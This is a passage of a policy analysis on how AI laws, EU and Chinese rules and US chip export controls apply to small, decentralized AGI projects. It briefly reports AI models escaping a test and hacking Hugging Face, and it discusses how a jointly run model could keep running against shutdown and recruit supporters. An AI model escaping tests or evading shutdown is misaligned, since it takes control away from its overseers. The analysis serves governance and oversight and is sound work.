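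Appenzeller and Perault are right that revenue is easier to check than training compute, which outsiders badly misjudged in Anthropic's case. Their argument about who can afford to comply is much weaker, because a lab with $8 billion from investors can pay for a safety framework more easily than a company that earns $500 million and loses money. They themselves point out that small developers receive large investments because training is so expensive.

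The revenue test also does little to protect start-ups that really are small, because the compute threshold already exempts them. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million at the prices assumed earlier, so anyone who can pay for one can also afford to write a safety plan.

This will change as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the same run will cost about $38 million in five years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above the threshold will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of the companies developing these models may be fairly small, and by then a revenue test could spare them a real burden.

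The size of the threshold matters as much as the decision to have one. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold and a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold, and they consider Colorado's low enough to catch many start-ups. California's threshold is $500 million. None of the three would cover a lab that earns nothing.

### Regulating the developer by what it spends

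A rule could instead be based on how much a developer spends, as New York's was at first. Before the amendment, according to JD Supra, the RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level.

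The earlier version would have treated the lab with no revenue as a large developer, because its run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would cost about $280 million. A lab with a single run just above 10²⁶ operations would also have qualified at today's assumed price. After two years of 30% annual improvement, however, that run would cost about $83 million, and a lab that trained only one such model would fall below the threshold.

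Ball and Ramakrishnan go further, with a trigger that doesn't depend on the model at all. Their sample wording covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending lets the rule apply before the money is spent, whereas a revenue test can't apply until there are sales.

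They argue that some of the worst risks come from how a company behaves, whatever the size of its models. Spies might steal a powerful training method from a careless lab, or a lab might secretly abolish the committee that was supposed to check its decisions. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, for example if one can act independently and a weaker one can explain how to make a biological weapon. A rule that applies to each model separately could miss all of these risks.

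Banking law offers a precedent. Regulators supervise a bank as an organization because its products change constantly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve each drug separately because it changes little after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. They would have developers disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals, including those of models still in training. This would cover labs that never release anything, which would never have to file a report due only at release.

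It is hard to say whether the $1 billion trigger would cover the lab in the example. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run. At 90%, the lab's $280 million run would imply total spending of about $2.8 billion, which would probably exceed $1 billion in at least one year. If the run were half the total, the lab would have spent $560 million and stayed below the trigger. Companies also have some freedom to decide what to call research, so a spending test is less predictable than a revenue test.

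A developer might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. That is a good answer for a frontier lab, but it depends on a single person or organization controlling the companies.

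They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to a bigger weakness, which is that a rule for the biggest spenders won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

### Small, dispersed and non-scaling projects

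The table compares the three approaches. The column for the state laws covers only their heavier duties.

| Project | State laws: 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Earlier RAISE Act: a frontier model and $100 million on computing | Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university group or hobbyist with little money | No | No | No |
| A lab with billions, no revenue and a run of 2 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Depends on its yearly spending |
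| Volunteers who train a model together | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| A rich lab with an unconventional design that needs little computing | No | No | Only if the design counts as covered research |

None of the three would cover a group like the one behind NARS, and lowering the financial limits would hardly change that, because the group has almost no revenue and spends very little. A $1 million revenue test would still miss it, while covering thousands of businesses that have nothing to do with AGI.

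In a dispersed project, it's unclear whose money to count. New York and Illinois define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a state could try to treat the participants in a shared training run as one developer, but it would then have to work out the group's revenue. Volunteers who don't control one another aren't affiliates, and the laws don't specify whether to add up the income of everyone who contributed a computer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has a similar gap. It applies to an individual or entity, and a thousand participants could each spend far less than $1 billion.

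The wording of these rules may exclude non-scaling projects, even well-funded ones. All three state laws cover only foundation models, meaning models trained on a broad data set. A system that learned mainly by exploring a simulated world might not qualify, however much computing it used. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe covered research as work on models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets", particularly deep neural networks. The word "particularly" leaves room for other designs, but a brain-like system that needed little data might fall outside the definition even if its developer spent $2 billion on it. Lawmakers could fix this by dropping the reference to data and defining the research by its aim, which the sample wording already mentions.

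### Which omissions are deliberate

Lawmakers deliberately left out small companies behind the frontier, as SB 53's findings show. New York's exemption for academic research is also deliberate. The lack of fines for frontier developers below the revenue test seems deliberate too, because the main penalty clause in each of the three laws covers only large frontier developers.

It is harder to tell whether the omission of a lab with billions of dollars and no revenue is deliberate. California's legislators knew they were lightening the law for some frontier developers. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments raised the revenue threshold and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. But the Department of Technology's annual review is also supposed to keep the "large" category aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". A lab with several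 billion dollars in the bank is well resourced in any ordinary sense, so its omission in California is better described as a blind spot. Its omission in New York is closer to a deliberate exemption, because legislators there dropped a spending test that would have covered the lab to match California's law.

The gaps for dispersed and non-scaling projects look unintentional in all three states. The phrase about people acting in concert might help cover a dispersed group, but it is common legal wording, so it doesn't show that lawmakers had shared training runs in mind.

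The lab with no revenue would be the easiest of these to cover. A state could keep the compute threshold and apply the heavier duties to any frontier developer with either $500 million in revenue or yearly spending above a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such either-or triggers, and California's Department of Technology could recommend one in its first review. Start-ups that can't afford a frontier training run would remain exempt. So would a rich lab whose new design needs less than 10²⁶ operations, unless the state also let spending alone trigger the duties.

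## Projects spread over several countries or many computers

People who build an AI system together over the internet may live in a dozen countries and belong to no organization. An oversight law may not apply to them if their work has no link to the territory the law covers, or if nobody in the group fits its definition of a developer. The EU, China and the US states deal with these problems differently.

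### When the EU's rules apply to developers abroad

Whether the EU AI Act applies to a developer depends more on where it supplies its AI than on where it is based. Article 2, as given in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act can therefore apply to a team in Texas that releases a model in the EU. It may impose no duties on a team in Berlin that never releases its model.

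Much depends on what counts as placing a model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Recital 97 mentions direct downloads, so a free download can count. The Act doesn't define commercial activity, but under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, it depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies a product and what they intend. By that test, even a nonprofit can engage in commercial activity. Hobbyists who share a model with no business purpose have a good argument that they don't. That argument would be harder to make for Covenant-72B, whose participants earned rewards through a cryptocurrency network.

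The Act reaches further outside the EU for AI systems, meaning complete products such as chatbots, than for the models inside them. It applies to a system's provider based elsewhere if someone in the EU uses the system's output. For example, it could apply to a group in Brazil that ran its program only there if a Spanish hospital used the program's diagnoses.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorized representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years after release and answers the Commission's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Commission's AI Office immediately. Having a representative gives officials someone in the EU to deal with, but only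 if the project has a person or body able to appoint one.

### The exemptions for research and open source

Article 2 exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts all research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university group can therefore build and test a very capable system without duties under the Act, as long as it keeps the system off the market and does not test it in real-world conditions.

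That makes sense for most software, which can do little harm before anyone outside the lab uses it. It makes less sense for AGI, because a capable system might cause harm during development, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The exception for real-world tests does not clearly cover such a case, because the Act defines these tests as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose, which would not include escaping.

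The research exemption is also hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission about models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a duty that can apply before training ends. A developer has to send the notice if it plans to release its model in the EU, but if it never plans to, it can argue that the Act doesn't yet apply to it.

Open-source projects have separate exemptions. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency, such as the rule that chatbot users must be told they are talking to a machine. Open general-purpose models have their own, narrower exemption, which applies only if the developer publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information and lets anyone use, change and share the model.

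A developer that does this doesn't have to appoint a representative or prepare technical documents for officials or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk, so the developer of an open model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP normally has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

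These provisions are from the Act as adopted in 2024. Holistic AI notes that an amending regulation changed the wording of Article 2 in 2026, so anyone relying on an exemption should check the current text.

### China and the US states

China's main rules for generative AI are its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. For an AGI project, this works much like the EU's research exemption, except that the Chinese rules apply once the project offers a public service, and it is unclear whether publishing a model counts as one.

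Under the Chinese rules, a provider can be an organization or an individual. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the internet regulator to have the relevant organizations take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it. Blocking keeps the service from people in China but does not stop its development.

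New York's law might apply to a pooled frontier training run even if only one participant is in Brooklyn, because it covers development that takes place partly in the state. Illinois has a similar rule. California's SB 53 has no such clause, and the state's courts presume that a law doesn't apply outside California unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A court also needs some connection between the defendant and the state. A company with customers in California would struggle to avoid SB 53 on these grounds, but a volunteer in Kenya who had never dealt with anyone in California probably could.

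### An open-source project in seven countries

Suppose 40 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and the United States build a language model together. They have no company and no product, and they publish the code and weights under an open license. Two maintainers, one in Germany and one in the United States, decide which changes to accept. Training took 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as Covenant-72B.

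In the EU, the starting point is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, they are not binding, but the Commission will use them to guide enforcement. The project's model would probably count as general-purpose under the test described in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), because it generates text and used more than 10²³ FLOP.

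If several parties build a model as a consortium, the guidelines usually treat either their coordinator or the whole group as the provider. The choice depends on the circumstances and any contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This group has no contracts, so an official would have to examine who does what, and the two maintainers seem most like coordinators. The Act allows an individual to be a provider, so the maintainers could be personally responsible. The website hosting the files would not become the provider just because the group uploaded them there.

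| | EU | China | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the developer? | Probably the maintainers or the whole group | Nobody, unless someone offers a service to the public in China | Nobody the laws cover, because the model is far below 10²⁶ operations |
| Who must report? | Nobody, though the provider must publish a summary of the training data | Nobody, unless there is such a service | Nobody |
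| Whom could a regulator fine? | The provider, if the release counts as commercial | Whoever offers the service | Nobody |
| What if training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations? | The provider must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents | No change | The group might count as a frontier developer with basic duties, but the states could not fine it |

Because the project has no turnover, the EU could fine it up to €15 million, but two volunteers with no project funds probably couldn't pay a fine near that limit. If both maintainers lived outside the EU, the Commission would also have trouble collecting. A German contributor who had only fixed a few bugs would not become the provider just because the Commission could take action against them.

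Under China's rules, a group member in Shanghai who puts the model on a public website as a chatbot becomes a provider and may need a security assessment. The other 39 members don't acquire the same duties merely because they helped build the model.

US state laws would become relevant to a larger training run, but they would have little practical effect. New York and Illinois could try to treat the volunteers as a group acting in concert. Because the group would have no revenue, it would have only the lighter duties, which carry no fines.

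If the project were a reasoning program like OpenCog instead of a language model, even fewer rules would apply. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data. The EU would probably treat the program as an open-source system and exempt it for most uses, and China's rules would apply only if it generated content for the public.

Regulators can sometimes sue a group that has no company or leader. In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, an online trading venture whose token holders ran it by voting. A federal court in California ruled in 2023 that the group was an association the regulator could sue. The court fined it about $644,000 and ordered it to take down its website. The regulator had also settled with the two founders for $250,000. However, Ooki DAO handled other people's money and had broken a law that applied to it. Regulators would gain much less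 by suing an AI project with no funds.

A group might still set up a foundation, because members of an unincorporated group can be personally liable for its debts in some countries. The foundation could hold the project's name, accept donations and appoint an EU representative. It would also give officials a clear provider to deal with, which most of the rules above would not.

### How separate groups train one model

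If the seven-country project had no data center, its members could pool their own computers, but home internet connections are far too slow for ordinary training, in which the chips share their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, over a typical home connection, would take about 5,000 years, because it would need about 235,000 exchanges lasting eight days each.

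Low-communication training avoids most of these exchanges. Each participant starts with the same model, trains it separately for many steps on its own share of the data, and records how much each parameter has changed. The participants then average their changes and apply the result:

θ_new = θ_old + α × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_R) / R

θ stands for the model's parameters, d₁ to d_R are the changes made by the R participants, and α sets how much of the average they apply. If α is 1 and three participants have raised a parameter by 0.002, 0.003 and 0.007, the new model raises it by 0.004. Everyone then starts the next round from the new model.

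DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, let participants train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. The participants in *Covenant-72B* trained for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. They sent only the largest changes, in a heavily rounded form, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This cut the data they sent by a factor of more than 146.

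Averaging makes training less efficient, because participants who train apart pull the model in slightly different directions. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data center to reach the same performance. The wasted operations still count toward a compute threshold, so a pooled project would reach it with a weaker model than a data center would.

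With DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research, a company that develops pooled training, instead splits the model into consecutive parts and gives each participant one. Data passes through the parts in order, and participants with the same part occasionally average some of their parameters. This lets people with a single graphics card help train a model that is too large to fit on it.

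### The largest public runs

The table lists the largest recent public runs with published figures. The compute for Consilience and Covenant-72B comes from the formula 6 × N × D.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 machines at once | Approved participants |
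| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not published | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in total | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 machines in total | Anyone with suitable hardware, subject to admission |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest of these runs so far. It used about one-twentieth of the EU's compute threshold and one two-hundredth of the threshold in the state laws. On standard tests it performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That is an achievement for a run over ordinary internet connections, but the model is still years behind the frontier.

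Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, and the average was 16.9. With all 20, the run processed about 236 million tokens every 21 minutes, equivalent to roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. At that speed, it would have taken nearly four years to reach the EU's threshold. Nearly 300 participants with the same equipment could have reached it in 100 days, if the network could have handled that many.

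Pluralis-8B is a better test of what individuals can do together. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the 40-day run, which ended in June 2026. (Agora is Pluralis's training system and is unrelated to the AGORA collection of laws.) Most of the contributors' machines had consumer graphics cards. The run accepted about 60 machines at a time, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of available computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable run in a data center.

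Finding volunteers was easier than turning their machines into a large training run. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, more than the system could handle, and 208 of them got in at least once. The whole run used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is about one-sixteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B and below the 10²³ that the EU uses as a sign of a general-purpose model.

An open project doesn't have to pool computers. Stanford's Marin project began training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026 and published its code, data and training records as it went. According to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), the plan was to use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 11 large Nvidia systems over about three months. That is more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B, but only about a quarter of the EU threshold. Outsiders can follow the work closely, and officials know which university to contact.

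Pooled training could grow quickly. Epoch AI found that the compute used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If growth continued at that rate from Covenant-72B, a pooled run would be roughly at the EU's threshold after one year and would reach the states' in less than two. But Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B was much smaller than either, so the recent evidence doesn't show a steady 20-fold annual rise.

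To judge how far the growth could go, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, briefly reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2020. A hundred days at that speed would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold but under the states'. Bitcoin's network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, suggests a much higher ceiling, since the same money spent on AI chips could pay for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

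The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker, because its miners earn money directly and their specialized chips can't train AI. A pooled training project would have to offer similar rewards without a finished product to sell. Epoch AI concludes that pooled projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. That seems right, but these projects could pass the EU's fixed threshold well before then.

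In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter model. If the model used every parameter for each token and had as much training data as Covenant-72B, training it would take about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU's threshold. The company that built Covenant-72B had already left the network, which was continuing without it.

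### One company's data centers or many independent participants

Frontier labs also train models across several sites, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. They propose the term "distributed" for this kind of training, which one organization coordinates, and "decentralized" for runs in which a community supplies the computers and nobody is in charge.

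Whether a project has one developer or many separate contributors matters more to a regulator than how many data centers it uses. A company that links five data centers is still one developer. It has to add up the operations from all five, it has revenue and staff, and it can stop the run. If 500 people together contribute the same amount of computing, each has done only a small part, and the law has to specify whether anyone is responsible for the total. The EU's guidance on consortia is clearer on this than the state laws are.

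Companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis have organized most of the public runs so far, even where strangers supplied most of the computers. A regulator could treat the organizing company as the developer without deciding what to do about each volunteer. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million. They also warn that low-communication methods could make large runs harder to detect, but the companies organizing the public runs advertise them to attract participants.

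Pluralis-8B shows how much control an organizer can keep. Pluralis decided which machines could join and gave each one a credential that expired unless the company renewed it. Its own machines ran the first and last parts of the model and some copies of every part in between. They also did all the averaging and saved copies of the model as it trained. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they hope to remove the need for central control.

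Covenant AI had less control over who took part, because anyone with the right hardware could register through a blockchain. But the run still relied on software that scored each contribution and chose which ones to use, and participants exchanged their results through a commercial storage service. Officials who wanted to halt a similar run could approach the storage company or whoever operated the scoring software. A fully decentralized project would avoid such central points, but no training system had done so when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025.

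### Who could switch off a jointly held model

Alexander Long of Pluralis named the hardest version of this the "No-Off Problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He writes that a few people can cut the power to a company's servers, but a model spread across many owners' computers keeps running as long as enough of them stay online. If the model earns money for its owners, each has a reason to stay and newcomers have a reason to join. A persuasive enough model might even recruit more people to run it.

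How hard such a project is to stop depends partly on who has the weights. When a developer publishes them, as Covenant AI did, anyone with enough hardware can keep a complete copy, and no one can recall every copy. Long proposes that nobody should be able to obtain the full model, so that participants can charge for its use. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops a way to train and run a model jointly without ever assembling its full weights.

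A simple calculation shows how durable such a model could be. Suppose it has seven parts, as Pluralis-8B did, and ten participants hold each one. If every participant has the same independent chance q of leaving, the chance that at least one copy of every part survives is

(1 − q¹⁰)⁷

If half the participants are expected to leave (q = 0.5), the model still has a 99% chance of surviving. Even if q is 0.9, the chance is about 5%, and new participants could then copy the surviving parts and rebuild the network. Persuading most participants to stop would therefore often not be enough.

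The same design could make a model easier to stop in an emergency than a published model, since every copy of a published model is complete. If all ten holders of one part stopped at once and nobody had a backup, the other 60 participants would be left with an incomplete model. But somebody would have to know who the ten were and be able to persuade or compel them to stop, perhaps in ten different countries.

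Long also considers whether outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining it and deliberately contributing bad work. This might work, at great expense to the attackers, against a network that checks contributions only occasionally, but not against one that can easily check them all. Developers want better checks to protect their runs from fraud and sabotage, so this emergency option disappears as their systems improve. Long thinks physically disrupting communications might then be the only way to intervene.

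It is already possible to run a large model across many people's computers, although it is slow. BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers each host part of an open model, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It runs the smaller 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at up to six tokens a second for a single user. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but an AI agent that needed a million tokens to finish a task would take almost two days. Kryś and colleagues note that published models still need specialized chips to run at scale. Those chips are mostly in data centers, where governments can intervene.

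Long argues that joint ownership would reduce the overall danger from advanced AI, even without an off switch. The public could see a model's data and training methods, no single company would control it, and participants could refuse to let anyone remove its safeguards. Long also expects less racing between companies, because people who pooled their computers could build larger models than any company could. Kryś and colleagues also see a benefit in spreading power more widely, and add that people might contribute private data if it never left their computers.

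Some of these benefits are plausible, but Long works for a company that would profit from this kind of training, and the argument about racing depends on pooled projects being far larger than they are. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pooled runs used about one-thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier runs. Until that gap closes, a jointly owned model adds another competitor and gives the frontier labs little reason to slow down. Participants might also vote to remove a safeguard if it reduced their income.

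The missing off switch is mostly a future problem, because the models that groups have trained together are too weak to be very dangerous and the organizers can still stop most training runs. Lawmakers could require openly declared projects above a certain size to keep a control like Pluralis's expiring credentials. A person or company would have to be responsible for using it, and would also be the obvious one to register as the developer. A project that had deliberately given up central control could not comply without changing its design, so the rule would have to apply before training began.

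## Export controls, chip rules and checks on cloud customers

A project with no company, no revenue and no fixed address still needs computers, so a government can try to reach it through whoever sells or rents them. The United States has the most developed rules of this kind, which are mainly meant to keep advanced chips away from China and certain other countries. They apply to a small AGI project only incidentally, because of where it is or who owns it.

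### Which chips the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. It rates chips by a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes the speeds comparable. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. The newer H100 performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,800.

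The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main cutoff at a total processing performance of 4,800, just low enough to include the A100. Some slower data-center chips are also covered if they pack enough performance into a small area. The controls can also cover chips made abroad. The bureau claims authority over the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because TSMC uses American technology to make them.

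Most gaming cards fall outside the controls, because a chip not designed or marketed for data centers is covered only if its TPP is at least 4,800. A few of the fastest cards reach that level, including Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300. The 2023 rule let sellers ship such cards to China after notifying the bureau, without a full license.

Gaming cards are powerful enough for a modest project. Eight RTX 4090s running at 40% of their rated speed could do about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in a year, more than half the computing used for Pluralis-8B, the pooled model described earlier. Soar and NARS need even less computing, and the controls on AI chips don't cover the ordinary processors they run on.

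### Who needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The framework would have required licenses to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted countries and buyers, and would have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

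The bureau formally withdrew it in November 2026 with a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule refers to "Super Intelligence" chips only because an executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence"; it isn't about superintelligent systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19 and also removed the control on model weights. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so details may still change.

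An exporter now needs a license to send a listed chip to any country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under one, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The requirement also covers much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The November rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on to others.

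Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau, even if the company itself is elsewhere (*BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*). The bureau confirmed this requirement in June 2026 (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)).

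| Buyer of a listed chip | Does the exporter need a license? |
|---|---|
| A university in Germany | No |
| A start-up in Brazil | Yes |
| The Brazilian office of a US company | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| The Berlin office of a Chinese company | Yes |
| A company in Shanghai | Yes |
| A data center in Japan that will rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Yes |

Exporters that need a license may still get one. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) presumed that it would deny applications to send China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It then began reviewing them case by case if the applicant met certain conditions.

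None of the answers in the table depends on whether the buyer is trying to build AGI. US export law neither restricts nor exempts that purpose. It does restrict exports for some other purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and the November rule exempts data-center work on commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see online.

Export controls can look arbitrary when applied to the seven-country volunteer project from the previous section, whose members all work on the same model. If each member ordered one H100, the exporter would need a license for the chips going to Brazil and China but not for those going to Germany, India, Japan or Kenya. The American member could buy one without an export license.

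A project that designs its own chips might also run into the controls. A chip factory that receives an order for an advanced design must presume that it is for a listed data-center chip, unless the designer has approval or the factory can show otherwise. The November rule reduced the ways to rebut this presumption for designers in certain countries. A start-up trying to build a brain-like processor could therefore need a license to receive its own chips, even if they were useless for training language models.

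### Checks before and after delivery

The exporter is the first to check whether the chip is on the list, where it is going and who owns the buyer. If the exporter needs a license, it applies to the bureau. It can't ignore warning signs, because the rules treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. But if the exporter correctly concludes that it doesn't need a license, the bureau doesn't review the sale. A ten-person AGI group in Germany could buy 50 H100s this way without any US official considering what the chips were for.

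The controls continue to apply after delivery. An owner may need a license to send a chip to another country or to transfer it to someone else in the same country. Under the November rule, the owner or operator of an overseas data center may also need a license if the center later begins supplying a lot of computing to companies from embargoed countries. These duties rarely affect an ordinary second-hand sale. If a German university sold eight old A100s to a local hobbyist, neither would normally need a license, and there is no public register to record the new owner.

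Nvidia itself will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for tracking Nvidia chips, Martin (2026) reported on November 30 in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool verifies each chip's identity and location so that the bureau can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

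Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the location verification tool covers 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has set no start date for the verification requirement. It also cites a CSET estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a university from a neighboring office. The requirement applies to cloud companies, so it won't cover a project that keeps a few chips in its own building.

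### Proposed location checks

Congress may soon require location checks on chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of three chip bills that could become part of the annual defense bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On December 3, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of bills to tighten chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Chip Security Act had not become law by then.

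The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic inspections, location signals or another method. Rehman wants any inspections to be random or at short notice. A larger limitation for overseeing small projects is that the bill covers only exported chips, so it would not affect a group that buys and uses its chips in the United States.

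The chip industry has disagreed about whether location signals are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this publicly, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

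A common proposal for checking a chip's location is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a coded question from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If the answer arrives a thousandth of a second after the question was sent, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area where the chip could be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

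A chip registry would give each advanced chip a unique identity and track it from the factory to its owner and eventually to its destruction. If it covered every listed chip, it could include a university group with just one, which no compute threshold or revenue test does. An official would then know that the group had the chip, but would still have to ask how the group was using it.

### Sharing technology with foreign colleagues

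US export law also covers sharing technical knowledge inside the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a citizen of another country, the law can treat this as an export to that country, known as a deemed export, and the company may need a license.

This affects some chip companies, because technology for designing or making advanced chips is often controlled, but it hardly affects a multinational AGI project that writes software. The rules don't apply to published information, which includes most open-source code, or to research results that a university intends to publish. A project usually needs no license to share unpublished AI software with colleagues from most countries, although US sanctions can still restrict work with people in places such as Iran or North Korea.

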